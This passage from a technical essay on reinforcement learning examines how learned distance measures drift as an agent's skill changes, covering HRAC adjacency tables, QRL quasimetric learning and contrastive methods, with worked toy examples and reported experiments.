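The remaining methods change what the distance measures. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the shortest transition distance as

d(A, B) = the lowest m(A→B) that any policy can achieve

By definition, this distance depends only on the environment. But computing it is often as hard as learning the best policy, so HRAC only estimates whether the agent can get from A to B within k steps. It divides the floor into cells and keeps a table of all pairs of visited cells, marking a pair as adjacent if a stretch of at most k steps in the agent's trajectories connects them. A neural network then learns from the table to place adjacent cells less than a fixed length apart and all other pairs farther apart than that length plus a margin.

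Although the definition doesn't depend on the policy, the data used to approximate it do. Zhang and colleagues need a varied set of policies to approximate the minimum, so they use the versions of the low-level policy from training. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) also describes the adjacency data as coming from a behaviour policy that changes over time. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) states that the table approaches the correct one given enough trajectories from different policies. This applies to the end of training, and the region can still grow before then.

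How long the region keeps growing depends on k. On the line, a beginner with p = 0.6 needs 50 steps on average to cover 10 cells, but has a 0.6¹⁰ (about 0.6%) chance of doing so in 10. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such trip is 99.8%. With k = 10, the region would therefore reach its full size early and stop growing. With k = 60, the chance of covering 60 cells in 60 steps is about 5 in 100 trillion, so the region would keep growing as the agent gained skill.

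The table can also wrongly mark states as adjacent by chance. The definition averages over all attempts under a policy, but the table records individual trips, so one lucky crossing of the icy ledge could mark both ends as adjacent. Zhang and colleagues prove their main results only for deterministic environments. They also added random noise to the ant's position in three tasks, and HRAC's final performance in two of them was similar at all three noise levels.

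In HRAC, a region that is too large does less harm than an expanding ε-sphere because the region limits which subgoals the high-level policy may choose and isn't used to judge whether the agent has succeeded. The low-level policy's reward is the negative straight-line distance to the subgoal. If the region grows, the high-level policy can pick subgoals farther away, which makes sense for a faster agent.

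Errors in the other direction may last longer. If no trip has connected two cells, the table treats them as too far apart, and the high-level policy learns not to choose one as a subgoal from the other. The agent then finds the connection only if it happens to make the trip while pursuing another subgoal.

HRAC performed about as well as a version with a perfect table taken from the simulator, and much better than a version that trained the network directly on pairs from stored trajectories, without a table. This suggests that combining evidence from many trajectories helps. However, the comparison measured task rewards, not how the regions changed during training.

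### Distances built from single steps

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, avoid counting the steps of whole trips. They use a quasimetric, a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but can differ between the two directions. If every step costs 1, their method, QRL, solves this problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states

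subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every observed step from s to s′

Wang and colleagues compare this with pulling apart two objects connected by several chains. The links have a fixed length, so the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can move. For example, suppose the data contain the steps A→B→C and A→D→E→C. By the triangle inequality, the first route caps the distance from A to C at 2, and the second caps it at 3. Maximising the distance therefore gives 2, even if the agent almost always took the longer route.

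This would remove the drift on the line. At p = 0.6 the agent needs 5 steps per cell on average, but each step still connects two neighbouring cells. Once the data include steps in both directions, QRL's distance to a cell 10 away is 10 and stays at 10 as p rises. The designer could set ε to 4 once, and the boundary would stay at 4 cells.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the method recovers the shortest distances exactly if it can represent every quasimetric, the constraint covers every possible step, and the random pairs cover the states well enough. In practice, a neural network enforces the constraint only on average and within a small tolerance.

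The policy can still affect QRL's learned distance through the data it collects. If the agent has never taken the shortcut around the table, QRL has no steps along it and treats the detour as the shortest path. The distance drops when the agent first takes the shortcut, and it could rise again if the program later deletes those steps. The distance therefore depends on where the agent has been, but not on how efficiently it usually travels.

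The method may also be less stable on a walking robot than it looks on the line. A step on the line always covers one cell, but a beginner ant may move only a fifth as far per step as an expert. If all the beginner's steps are that short, covering 10 cells takes a chain of 50 steps. The distance then falls from 50 to 10 as the ant learns to move faster, just as the average step count would.

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided its positions and speeds into 160 by 160 cells and collected data with random actions. QRL's distances closely matched the true shortest ones. Its agent scored 85.6 at reaching nine different states, on a scale where perfect knowledge of the environment gives 100. A planner with exact knowledge of only the steps in the data scored 75.9, so missing data alone lowered its score by 24 points.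 QRL presumably did better because its network generalised to steps that were not in the data.

In simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent collected its own data using the learned policy with some noise. QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the experience that a contrastive method needed. This shows that such a distance can guide a policy while both are being learned, but the experiments didn't track whether the distance between fixed states changed. Wang and colleagues also suggest that when the network predicts a short distance between two states but the agent has never seen a short path between them, the agent should test the prediction by trying to make the trip. That would produce the data to correct a distance that is too low.

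Q-learning also aims at the shortest distance, but Wang and colleagues point out a weakness when actions are continuous. Computing the label requires the best next action, but the program can't check infinitely many actions, so it uses the one a jointly trained policy would choose. The labels therefore measure that policy's performance.

### Contrastive distances

Contrastive methods train a network to recognise which states belong together. For a state s and an action a, the network gives every candidate state a score f and learns to pick out the one that really came later in the trajectory:

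loss = −log [ e^f(true later state) / sum of e^f over all candidates ]

If the true state scores 2 points more than each of three other candidates, the network gives it a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.34. The network gives high scores to states that the agent often reaches soon after s, so a higher score works like a shorter distance.

These scores depend on the policy that produced the trajectories, and the triangle inequality alone does not remove that dependence. On MountainCar, Wang and colleagues found that the contrastive method mostly reproduced the values of the random policy behind the data. Its agent scored 53.8 in reaching the nine states. Replacing its network with a quasimetric one, which enforces the triangle inequality, raised the score to 72.3, but the learned values still did not capture the structure of the best decisions.

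On the line, states 10 steps apart in a trajectory are 2 cells apart on average at p = 0.6 and 10 cells apart at p = 1. The score for a cell 10 away should therefore rise as the agent improves, and a fixed threshold on the score would accept more distant cells. The scores could also change even if the agent's speed stayed the same, because the other candidates tend to lie farther away as the agent explores farther, which makes the true state easier to pick out.

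Recent work has mostly improved other parts of these methods. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches from 2025, one that uses networks of 1,000 layers and one that builds symmetries into the network. Neither change by itself makes the trajectories independent of the policy.

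One method deals with inaccurate distances early in training, when the network has seen few states near a distant goal. It keeps a pool of 512 recently visited states. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 of them and picks the best match for the goal according to the network. The policy then receives the direction and distance to that state in the network's embedding space. After training, it receives the direction and distance to the goal instead. In nine simulated environments, the method did better than a standard contrastive agent on most final measures, but it clearly failed on one task, AntSoccer.

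Swaminathan and colleagues train the network and the policy together on the agent's own experience, so the learned distance can still drift. If all distances shrank by the same factor, the direction would stay the same, but the policy would receive a smaller distance for the same physical gap.
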